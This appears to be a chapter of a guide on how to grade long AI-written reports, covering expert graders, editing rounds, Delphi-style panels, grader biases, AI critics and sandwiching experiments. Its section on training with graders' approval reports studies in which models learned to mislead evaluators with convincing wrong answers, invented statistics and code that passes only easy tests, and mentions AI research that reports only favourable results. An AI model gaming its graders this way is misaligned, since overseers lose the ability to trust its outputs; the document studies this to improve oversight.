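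A second check is to include human work among the AI outputs. For *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, ten AI tools and four surgeons in training wrote short reviews from the same prompt. Three experienced surgeons graded the texts, which were labelled with random numbers, without knowing how many came from an AI. An organiser could do the same by paying another researcher to answer the owner's question. At $60 an hour, six eight-hour days would cost $2,880, about as much as each agent's API credits. If this researcher fails too, the task may be too hard to do in six days. After grading, the owner should guess who wrote each paper, because hiding the author's identity does little good if the style reveals it.

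The owner has already written a paper on the question, which can be compared with the AI's. *Science or Slop?* (2026), a benchmark for finding scientific failures in AI-written papers, uses such pairs, matching each AI paper with a human one on the same research problem. A second expert, who wouldn't recognise the owner's paper as she would, could read both papers in the same format and without names. If this expert accepts the owner's paper and rejects the AI's, the owner's verdict looks much sounder. If the expert rejects both, the bar may be too high, or the expert may have missed what was good about the owner's paper.

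When the two graders disagree about the AI's paper, the organiser should ask the person who posed the question which fault decided her verdict, then see whether the second expert can confirm it. The second expert could easily confirm Gulluoglu and colleagues' complaint that the datasets were nearly identical, since anyone can compare them, but could not confirm an objection like "I would have done it differently".

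### Grading the water-mains report

A city might run a shadow evaluation on a question about its water mains that its planner has already answered. It has little need for the model's report, but it can learn whether to trust the model with similar questions that nobody has studied.

The question's owner here is the planner who spent six months on the city's appraisal, not the councillor who commissioned it or the person who typed the prompt. The appraisal has to be unpublished, and the model needs the same records the planner had, or she will blame it for missing things it couldn't have found. If her department would gain a large budget from replacing the pipes, the organiser should choose another owner, such as a consultant who did much of the analysis. If nobody has worked on the question for long, the city should use an ordinary panel of reviewers.

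Before opening the report, the planner writes two pages and gives them to the organiser. They contain her conclusion and how sure she is, the records a careful investigator should use, the approaches she tried and dropped, and the minimum a usable report must do. For instance, the report must compare replacing all the pipes, replacing only the pre-1940 cast-iron ones, and repairing pipes as they fail.

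She then reads the brief and all 6,000 words, and gives a first verdict on whether a reasonable council should act on the recommendation. Next she checks the calculations and sources behind the decisive claims, and changes her verdict if necessary. She shouldn't see the model's own reviews until she has finished, because they could suggest faults or reassure her. Meanwhile, an outside engineer reads the planner's appraisal and the model's report, with names removed and both in the same format.

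| Task | Planner | Outside engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the bar | 3 hours | None |
| Reading and first verdict | 2 hours | 4 hours for two reports |
| Checking decisive claims | 6 hours | None |
| Writing reasons | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Discussing disagreements | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 14 hours | 6 hours |

These times are rough estimates, and work that involves a lot of code or data takes longer to grade. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that experts typically spend dozens of hours grading one AI attempt to reproduce a research paper.

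Suppose the model recommends relining the old pipes (coating them on the inside) instead of replacing them. The planner rejects the report, while the engineer would accept it. If the planner can produce inspection records showing that the pipes are too corroded to reline, and the model had access to those records, her rejection should stand. If her only reason is that the city has never relined its pipes, the organiser should go with the engineer's verdict or ask a third expert.

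## Improving the work or the grade in rounds

An expert who rejects the water-mains report may know how to fix it, so people can take turns improving it. The planner could correct what it says about corroded pipes, then pass it to an accountant to redo the costs. Graders can instead leave the report unchanged and revise their grades after reading one another's reasons. An organiser can also grade the report by measuring how much editing it needs before it is acceptable.

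### Taking turns to improve a text

*Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared taking turns with working alone on three tasks. Mechanical Turk workers either saw earlier workers' answers or did not.

| Task | Taking turns | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture (rating out of 10) | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Suggesting company names (average rating out of 10) | 6.4 | 6.2 |
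| Deciphering blurred text (words correct) | 65% | 62% |

Little and colleagues compared two ways of having six workers describe each of 30 pictures. In one, the workers took turns editing the best description so far, and five voters chose between the old version and the new one. In the other, the workers wrote separate descriptions and voters picked the best. Taking turns gave significantly better results, but only because it produced longer descriptions (336 characters on average, compared with 241), which raters preferred. The advantage disappeared after the researchers allowed for length. A longer description of a picture can hold more facts, so the gain may be real, but a policy report that grows with every editor may just become harder to read.

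Seeing earlier answers also made people's ideas more alike. For an online chat company, the first three workers in the chain used the word "chat" in all 15 of their names, while the corresponding three who worked alone used it in 3 of 15. Names improved on average as workers saw more examples, but for four of the six companies the highest-rated name came from someone working alone.

The difference between 65% and 62% on the blurred text could easily be due to chance. One chain of workers went badly wrong. Its passage told visitors not to touch anything in a house full of old and expensive things, but early guesses turned it into an invitation to ask for anything they needed, and later workers only adjusted the details. After 16 workers, 30% of the words were right. Several people working alone deciphered the same passage almost perfectly, so the blurring can't explain the failure.

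Editors of the water-mains report could get stuck in the same way. In the picture task, only 17% of workers ignored the existing text and started again. If the draft presents the choice as replacing all the pipes or none, an accountant will probably correct the costs of both options without asking whether to replace only a fifth. Little and colleagues suggest starting several chains separately and continuing with the best one. For a long report, three people could each write a one-page outline before seeing the others', which takes far less work than writing three full drafts.

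### Feedback from a checklist or an expert

Authors can also revise their own work after feedback. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to review six products the workers owned. Some workers got no feedback. Others assessed each of their own reviews with a checklist, which asked, for example, whether they had compared the product with others. For the rest, an expert filled in the same checklist and could add comments.

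| | No feedback | Self-assessment | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of first drafts (out of 9) | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
| Revised after feedback | Not possible | 24.8% | 56.5% |
| Dropped out | 47% | 78% | 61% |

Both kinds of feedback were associated with significantly better work, and the difference between them was not significant. The quality scores are for first drafts, so any improvement came from feedback on earlier reviews. Revision then improved the work slightly further. A copy editor who didn't know which version was which gave the originals an average score of 5.58 and the revisions 5.87.

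The dropouts weaken this result. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that if poor writers left when they realised they would have to assess their work, the average would rise even if nobody learned anything. However, the scores of workers who assessed themselves also rose by about a quarter of a point with each review. Dropouts explain this less easily because the analysis allowed for differences between workers, but it included only 20 people from the self-assessment group.

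Self-assessment may improve work, but it is a poor way to grade it. Workers rated their own reviews 7.9 on average, while the expert rated them 6.1, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.20. Repeating the self-assessment may not help much either. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested reviewed their own drafts many times, but mostly responded by adding caveats.

### Scheduling experts on one report

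If a text needs several kinds of expertise, someone has to decide who works on it and when. Schmitz and Lykourentzou treat this as a scheduling problem. In their model, each worker adds a fixed amount of quality to a job, charges a fixed wage and is free only on certain days. Only one person can work on a job at a time, and nobody can return to the same job. A job is complete when the quality its workers have added reaches a set threshold and their wages are within its budget.

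In a version of their example, a long report needs 5 points of quality and has a budget of 5, and a short one needs 4 points and has a budget of 4.

| Worker | Quality added | Wage | Free on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | 2 | 1 | Monday and Wednesday |
| Engineer | 3 | 2 | Tuesday |
| Economist | 2 | 3 | Wednesday |

The engineer and the editor can complete the long report, and the economist and the editor can complete the short one. But the editor has to do the short report first, because if she spends Monday on the long one, she and the economist both have to work on the short one on Wednesday, which the rules forbid.

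On a real platform, nobody knows who will be free next week, so Schmitz and Lykourentzou's algorithm assigns jobs one day at a time, searching for the pairings of workers and jobs that give the most expertise for the money. In a simulation of 600 jobs, of which no schedule could complete more than 515, their algorithm completed 355 and the best of four simpler methods completed 114.

The simulation adds up each worker's contribution to quality, so an engineer who adds 3 points and an economist who adds 2 always produce 5 points of work, even if the economist's section contradicts the engineer's. Quality doesn't add up this way in the water-mains report. The simulation therefore shows that the algorithm schedules workers well, but not that successive experts produce a sound argument.

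Schmitz and Lykourentzou also ran a live test in which crowd workers took turns writing news articles about self-driving cars and a football corruption scandal. After each contribution, 50 other workers graded the article. The algorithm brought five of its six articles to the required quality within eight days, compared with three of six for one of the simpler methods. With so few articles, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 27% of the time.

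This test measured quality after each contribution instead of assuming it, but doing that for a long report would take many hours. If fifty people each spent 20 minutes grading the water-mains report, every round would take almost 17 hours of their combined time, and they might miss a contradiction between two sections.

### Deciding which changes to keep

Taking turns works only if someone can tell whether an edit made the text better. Suppose 60% of edits improve the water-mains report, and judges who compare the old and new versions are right 80% of the time. They accept a good edit in 48% of rounds (0.6 × 0.8) and a bad one in 8% (0.4 × 0.2), or six good edits for each bad one. Judges who guess accept a good edit in 30% of rounds and a bad one in 20%, or three good edits for every two bad ones.

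If a bad edit does as much harm as a good one does good, guessing is worse than having no judges. Over 100 rounds, judges who guess let in 10 more good edits than bad ones, while an organiser who accepts everything gets 20 more. In general, if p is the share of edits that improve the text and a is the judges' accuracy, then

net gain per round = p × a − (1 − p) × (1 − a) = p + a − 1

As the text gets better, p, the share of edits that are improvements, falls. With judges who are right 80% of the time, further rounds do more harm than good once p drops below 20%. The organiser should stop earlier if the parts of the report depend on one another, because one bad edit can do more damage than ten good ones can repair. For example, an editor who shortens the risk section may delete the only sentence that explains why the recommendation covers just the cast-iron pipes.

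*POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that manages such rounds. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model for making decisions when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is the quality of the old and new versions. After each step, the program updates its estimates of both, then pays 5 cents for another edit, pays 1 cent for another vote, or stops.

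Dai and colleagues tested it on descriptions of 40 pictures. For the same money, the program's descriptions scored an average of 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for a fixed routine that asked for two votes each round and a third if they differed. Matching the program's quality with the fixed routine cost 28.7% more. The program bought no votes in the first two rounds, when it calculated that most edits would probably help, and generally bought more in later rounds, when the texts were harder to improve. An organiser could use experts' time in the same way, accepting obvious early corrections and saving careful comparisons for later drafts.

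The program's definition of quality suits long reports less well. A text has quality q if an average careful worker has a probability of 1 − q of improving it, so a text that nobody can improve is perfect. But in Little's experiment, once 16 workers had settled on a wrong reading of the blurred passage, that reading was hard to improve even though most of its words were wrong. Editors may stop finding improvements to the water-mains report because it is excellent, or because they have all accepted its mistaken assumption.

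### Revising grades after reading other people's reasons

Graders can also work in rounds without changing the report. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s to collect experts' forecasts. For grading a report, it could work like this:

1. Each grader reads the whole report alone, gives a verdict and writes down the reasons.
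2. The organiser sends everyone the verdicts and reasons without names.
3. Each grader checks the other reasons against the report, then keeps or changes the verdict and explains why.
4. The organiser repeats the exchange until verdicts stop changing, then reports any disagreement that remains.

Because the exchange is anonymous, a professor's praise carries no more weight than a junior engineer's objection. But graders can still see which verdict is more popular and may move towards it without a good reason. The organiser can reduce this pressure by circulating only the graders' reasons, without their verdicts. Summarising an objection can weaken it, so it's safer to pass on the graders' own words.

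Alternatively, the organiser can have two graders who disagree argue it out in writing. Each writes down the reason that decided their grade and the passages it relies on. The other has to accept the reason or explain what is wrong with it. Then both grade again, though they don't have to agree. If the engineer says the report forecasts breaks from only two winters, the economist has to answer that point and can't just reply that the report is thorough.

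Agreement after such an exchange is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose three graders each judge a report correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, and then resolve their disagreements in one of several ways.

| How they settle their differences | All three agree | Final verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, majority vote | 37% | 78% |
| Everyone follows the senior grader | 100% | 70% |
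| Everyone follows the majority | 100% | 78% |
| Anyone who is right convinces the others | 100% | 97% |

All three kinds of discussion end in complete agreement, but following the senior grader makes the verdict less accurate than a simple vote. Discussion helps most when a grader can demonstrate a fault. For example, a grader who notices that the cost table contradicts the recommendation can point to both pages. It's much harder to demonstrate that a report's advice is unwise, so a confident speaker may have more influence there.

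Little's blurred passages offer some evidence on accuracy, because the right words were known. Seeing other people's guesses made no significant difference to accuracy on average. Workers who saw them spent less time, 130 seconds compared with 159, and one complained that the words already filled in made it hard to see anything else. However, these workers saw guesses without reasons, so they couldn't tell a well-founded guess from a careless one, whereas a grader who receives an argument with page references can check it.

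Evidence from longer work, such as the comparison of NeurIPS committees, mostly concerns agreement and doesn't show whether discussion makes verdicts more accurate. An organiser can test this with two versions of a report, one sound and one with a planted flaw. Both are needed because testing the flawed version alone could hide most of the harm discussion does. Suppose 8 of 20 graders reject the flawed version because of the flaw, and 17 do after they exchange reasons. Of 20 other graders who read the sound version, 18 accept it at first, but only 11 do after someone raises a persuasive but mistaken objection. Discussion produced nine more correct verdicts on the flawed version and seven fewer on the sound one, so overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 70%.

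Graders should record their verdicts and reasons before they see anyone else's. They have to read the report anyway, so the extra work is little more than writing a few sentences. Independent verdicts let the organiser measure reliability and tell whether an objection came from three people or from one person who persuaded two others. If a grader drops a serious objection during the discussion, the organiser can ask why. Without the first verdicts, a unanimous panel may look more certain than it was.

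People may defend a verdict because they have put it in writing, so the organiser should make clear that changing it is nothing to be ashamed of. The council should see both the first and later verdicts. If two of three graders first rejected the report and all three later accepted it, the council needs to know whether someone found the supposedly missing cost estimate on page 14 or the objectors just gave in.

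### Using the amount of editing as a grade

A manager who receives an AI report may care less about its score than about how long it will take to fix. Translation agencies deal with a similar question when they pay people to correct machine translations, which is called post-editing. An agency can record the time this takes, or calculate an edit rate:

edit rate = words inserted, deleted or replaced / words in the corrected text

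If an editor replaces 3 words in a translation that ends up 20 words long, the edit rate is 15%. Comparing a translation with its corrected version is fairer than comparing it with someone else's translation, because two good translations can use quite different words. Researchers also count changed characters using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

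Editing effort is a fairly good measure of translation quality because the original text determines the meaning, and an editor can correct many errors immediately. But an error that takes one word to correct can still be serious, such as a missing "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. This is why the professionals in Freitag's study marked how severe each error was as well as where it occurred.

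In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, written by three language models. They labelled each edit with one of seven categories, such as cliché, unnecessary explanation or awkward phrasing. They made 8,035 edits, about 7.6 per paragraph, and scored each paragraph before and after editing.

Edits provide more information than a score because they show where the problem is and what a better version looks like. A developer can use the two versions as a training example, with the edited one marked as better. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this is more useful than asking someone to choose between two outputs that may both be bad. The writers' scores for their own edited versions could be inflated, like the self-ratings in Dow's study. But in a separate comparison, experts largely preferred the paragraphs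 that other experts had edited, so the edits probably improved the writing.

With this method, a writer took around three hours to edit a batch of 25 paragraphs, averaging about 205 words each, at a cost of $100. At the same rate per word, editing the water-mains report would take three and a half hours and cost about $117. The editing would improve the sentences, but all seven categories concern wording, style or detail, and none covers a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence.

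The amount of editing also depends on the editor. In *Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine-written texts with edited versions, the experts' average edit percentage was 70%, while two language models that edited such texts averaged 60% and 80%. The core content stayed consistent even in heavily edited texts, so a high edit percentage may mean that an editor disliked the style of a text whose content was sound. Chakrabarty's writers could make as many changes as they liked, so their edits also included improvements beyond what an acceptable text needed.

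The number of changes to a long report can be a very poor guide to its faults. Suppose the water-mains report has about 36,000 characters and one of the following problems.

| Problem | Characters to change | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy sentences throughout | 12,000 | Four hours of editing |
| The word "not" is missing from the recommendation | 4 | One minute, once somebody notices |
| The costs cover every pipe, but the evidence supports replacing a fifth | 5,000 | Two days of new calculations |
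| The repair log is too incomplete to support any forecast | No edit would fix it | Years of better record-keeping |

The wordy report is the worst by edit distance, although the council could safely act on it as it stands. Editing time is a better measure because it includes the time spent on new calculations. But neither measure works for the incomplete repair log. An expert can state that flaw in one sentence, and adding the sentence makes the report more honest but doesn't give the council a usable recommendation. If an editor misses the flaw and spends an hour polishing the prose, the report will still get a very good grade.

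The organiser should therefore ask the expert, before any editing starts, whether the report is acceptable, could be made acceptable by editing, or needs new research. Only a report that editing can repair should get a grade based on editing time. The expert should make the fewest changes that would let the council use the report, leave matters of taste alone, and record separately how long she spent on language, facts and argument. Someone else should judge the edited version, since the expert may overrate her own work.

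Editing time is more informative if the organiser also knows how long it would take to write the report from scratch. If a consultant could write it in 40 hours, a model's draft that needs 10 hours of editing saves up to 30, while a draft that needs 45 takes longer than starting from scratch. The organiser should also count the time spent reading the draft and checking its claims, because a consultant writing a new report wouldn't have to do either.

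## Grading errors on long, fluent outputs and the effect of AI critics

Graders of long, well-written texts tend to read too little, reward length, mistake confidence for correctness and overlook what is missing. For example, an editor might polish the water-mains report without noticing its main flaw. An AI critic, a model that points out possible flaws for a person to check, can prevent some of these errors, but graders may rely on it too much.

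### Reading too little

A grader who skims a report reads only the summary, headings and tables, and guesses the rest. The summary usually agrees with the recommendation, so the grader misses a contradiction later in the report.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) incidentally measured how hurried reading affects accuracy. Participants had five minutes to answer a four-option multiple-choice question about a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Four participants averaged 49% correct, compared with a published figure of 93.5% for readers without a time limit. A fifth, apparently a gifted speed-reader, scored 89%, and the researchers excluded this person from the results. So a short reading time is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that someone skimmed.

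The manager can check which parts of the output a grader's comments address. If eight of ten comments on the water-mains report concern the summary and the first section, the grader probably read little else. The manager can also ask graders how sure they are. Bowman's hurried readers reported an average confidence of 38%, so they knew they were largely guessing, but a crowd grader paid by the piece has less reason to admit to guessing.

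Fatigue has a similar effect, but it develops during the day. A manager can detect it by planting flaws in reports and giving the reports to graders in random order. If graders catch 80% of the flaws in their first report of the day and 50% in their fifth, they should be reading fewer reports a day.

### Rewarding length

Graders can't check every claim in a long report, so they may treat its length as a sign of careful work. A longer text is also more likely to mention something the grader hoped to see. Little's raters, for example, preferred longer descriptions of pictures.

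Training can make this preference much more harmful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model to score well with an automated judge, which had itself been trained on Stack Exchange votes. The model's answers became longer and worse.

Longer reports may be better, so a correlation between length and grades doesn't prove bias. A manager can test for bias by having an editor cut the water-mains report from 6,000 words to 4,000, removing only repetition, and having an engineer confirm that nothing important is gone. Ten graders then read each version. Suppose the long one averages 7.4 and the short one 6.6. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be chance. The same gap across ten reports would be strong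 evidence that graders reward length.

### Taking confidence for correctness

People use a speaker's tone to judge how much the speaker knows. This works fairly well when speakers sound cautious about things they are unsure of, but a model can write in any tone on any subject.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how tone affects crowd graders. Models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and another to be cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers carefully marked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

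The crowd workers found too few factual errors, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They also rated assertive texts higher, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality. That correlation alone is weak evidence that assertiveness biased them, since good answers may also sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own error counts is stronger evidence, though the researchers acknowledge that their counts weren't an unbiased standard. The experiment also used models from 2023 and texts much shorter than a policy report.

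These graders were paying attention. In a related experiment with the same kind of workers, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different request, and graders rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these mismatched answers as factually wrong more often, although their instructions were to judge facts independently of the request. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have influenced their separate ratings. Attention checks therefore won't identify graders who are swayed by a confident tone.

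A manager can test whether tone sways graders by using reports that an expert has already checked. If graders missed 60% of the false claims that were stated flatly and 30% of those that were hedged, tone is probably influencing them. But the flatly stated errors may also be harder to find, so a fairer test is to write the same claims in both tones and give each version to a different group. Reports should still hedge where the evidence is weak. A report that says pipes "will" last 100 years when the evidence only supports "may" deserves a lower grade for overstating the evidence.

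### Training a model on graders' approval

If graders approve of convincing errors, a model trained on their approval may produce more of those errors. Wen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains an automated judge to predict people's verdicts and then trains a model to get high scores from that judge.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers ran this task with two automated judges, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on verdicts about this task. In the second task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one. Instead of using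 an automated judge, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general judge | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judge | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

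The models' actual correctness barely improved. Less effort doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented statistics were more believable. But the evaluators were weak judges even before the training, when they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for someone guessing between two answers.

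Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The training program had cut the passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The automated judge never saw the passage, so in those cases the model could earn a higher reward only by sounding better.

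Other researchers repeated the training with the general judge, using a newer model and giving both the model and the judge the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The original result is therefore fragile. The first researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation, but their paper hadn't mentioned these limits.

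Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human part of the study, so Wen's finding that evaluators approved more of the model's wrong outputs after its training still stands. The doubt is about how often ordinary training would produce such a model. An organiser could create a setup like the faulty one by accident. If graders judge the water-mains report without the repair log, and the model never had the log either, a developer who trains on their grades mostly rewards persuasive writing.

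### Overlooking what is missing

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the reader has no sentence to question. Evaluators in Wen's programming task had a similar problem with cases they didn't think to test. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full set averaged 34. They carefully checked the cases they thought of, but incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all of those tests and fail others. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's version passed 58.3%, but its faults were easier for the evaluator to find.

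Sometimes the text gives no hint of what the author left out. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, cites a study by Luo and colleagues on faults in AI-run research, such as reporting only the results that turned out well. Checking the logs and code revealed these faults far more effectively than reading the finished paper. The water-mains report could have the same fault if the model tried six forecasts of pipe breaks and reported only the most alarming one.

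To see whether graders overlook omissions, a manager can sort their comments into those about what is in the report and those about what is missing. If 200 reviews contain hardly any comments about missing material, either the reports are very complete or the graders aren't looking for omissions. To help find out which, the manager can remove the comparison with repairs from a sound report and count how many graders ask for it.

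### What an AI critic does

An AI critic reads the report and lists possible flaws, ideally with the passage and the reason for each. It can reread 6,000 words without tiring. The grader checks every item against the report and its sources, then decides the grade and remains responsible for it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries that answered a question about a text. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The researchers also found signs that models may recognise flaws they don't mention, so a short list of criticisms doesn't prove that the critic found no other flaws.

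McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained LLM critics to find errors in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Most of that data wasn't code, so the critics were useful beyond the task they were trained on.

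The critics also invented bugs. Human reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer invented ones, so the reviewers' main contribution was to remove false alarms.

Weeding out a critic's false alarms takes time. Suppose a critic lists 12 possible flaws in the water-mains report, 4 of them real, and checking each takes 8 minutes. The engineer spends 96 minutes to confirm 4 flaws, or 24 minutes per real flaw. That is worthwhile if one of them reverses the recommendation, but not if all four are misprints. False alarms are easier to dismiss in code, where a reviewer can run the program, than in a report. If a critic wrongly objects that a forecast ignores soil acidity, a grader without the right knowledge may reject a sound report.

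### Showing graders evidence or a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which kind of help works best. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence score. The test material was 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Careful human raters had already labelled them accurate or inaccurate.

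The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of crowd raters. But the raters did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, scoring 71.3% to its 60.5%. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

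| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |

Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts followed them even when they were wrong, despite several warnings that the assistant could be mistaken. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit, so only the raters who saw search results and quotations became significantly more accurate overall. Another Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the same risk, that a rater who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

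The improvement from evidence alone is uncertain. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, and only evidence alone produced a significant overall gain (p = 0.023). Assuming the comparisons are independent, at least one of the nine would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time even if none had any effect. In a later round, the combination of fact-checker and evidence-assisted raters reached 91.3%, but the researchers compared this with the 89.3% from raters who had worked earlier without help, and many raters had practised in the meantime.

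With practice, unassisted raters' individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7% by the third round. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and the critic's full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them less accurate. A critic that helps new graders may therefore make experienced ones less accurate, so managers should keep comparing both groups' work with and without it.

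This study used single sentences, which are much easier to label than whole reports. Without labelled reports, an organiser can't easily tell when a model's confidence in its verdict on a report is reliable.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to test how much help non-experts need to judge as well as experts. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less reliable than experts. The non-experts work with the model and try to reach the right answers without help from experts. Afterward, the experts judge how well they did.

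In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, the raters were weaker than the assistant, and the assistant was weaker than expert fact-checkers, as one of the study's researchers explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight*.

Bowman and colleagues used a simplified version in which known answers replaced the experts. Their participants could chat with a model while answering specialised exam questions or timed questions about stories.

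| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

One way to summarise such a result is

share of the gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

The model's help closed 55% of the gap on exam questions (18.2 / 32.8) and 63% on stories (28.2 / 44.9). These figures come from only eight people, after the researchers excluded the two who did very well alone. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which would have helped them learn when to trust the model, whereas a grader of policy reports doesn't get that feedback.

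Many participants asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up in the story, which let them use its speed without relying on its answers being correct. They found it better at questions of fact than at questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent things or rely on weak hints in the text. When the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 88% of the time on stories and 81% on exam questions.

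A developer could run the same test on policy reports. Trained raters would grade some reports alone and others with a critic, and a panel of engineers and economists would supply the reference verdicts. Experts disagree about whole reports, so the upper limit for raters should be how often another expert matches the panel. If raters match the panel 60% of the time alone and 66% with the critic, and an outside expert matches it 72% of the time, the critic has closed half the gap between the raters and the expert. But if the experts on the panel share a mistake, raters who repeat it will be scored as correct.

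### Training with few expert judgements

Even if experts can judge a report well, they can't read the many thousands of outputs a model produces during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to get more use from each expert judgement on "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to verify. One model wrote 1,000-word stories, and another 1,000-word plans for alignment research experiments.

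A cheap automated judge graded most of the work. Training against it improved the writing at first, but within a few hundred steps the expert's scores began to fall while the judge's kept rising. The remedy is to keep collecting written reviews from the expert as the model changes and retraining the judge on them. For the experiment plans, this matched the improvement from direct expert grading with a tenth as many expert reviews. For the stories, matching it took a third as many reviews, and a twentieth as many gave about 80% of the improvement.

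Judges that learned from full written reviews held up much better than judges that learned only from scores, which is a good reason to ask graders to explain their scores. But the "expert" in this study was a stronger model whose scores for the same story varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100, and human experts disagree far more. One of the methods that needed fewer expert reviews still used about 3,000 for stories and achieved only 35% of the possible improvement. If each policy report takes two hours to review, 3,000 reviews would take one person about three years.

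### AI reviewers as second readers

Some tools write a complete review of a research paper instead of a list of possible flaws. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested one of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, on 200 ICLR 2025 submissions, half accepted and half rejected by the conference. The tool gives scores but no decision, so the researchers read its reviews and labelled each as favouring acceptance or rejection. By their labels, it would have accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

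An organiser would learn only a little from these verdicts. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions. If the tool favours a paper, the chance that the conference accepted it rises to 41%, and if the tool opposes it, the chance falls to 19%. The tool's scores separate accepted and rejected papers just as weakly, averaging 5.59 for accepted papers and 5.34 for rejected ones. Given how widely the scores spread, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time.

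Zhang and colleagues point out that human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points between the groups. That comparison is unfair to the tool because those scores helped determine which papers were accepted. A second human committee is a better comparison. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a committee was about three times as likely to accept a paper if the other committee had accepted it. The tool was only about one and a half times as likely to favour a paper if ICLR had accepted it. The conferences differ, so this comparison is rough.

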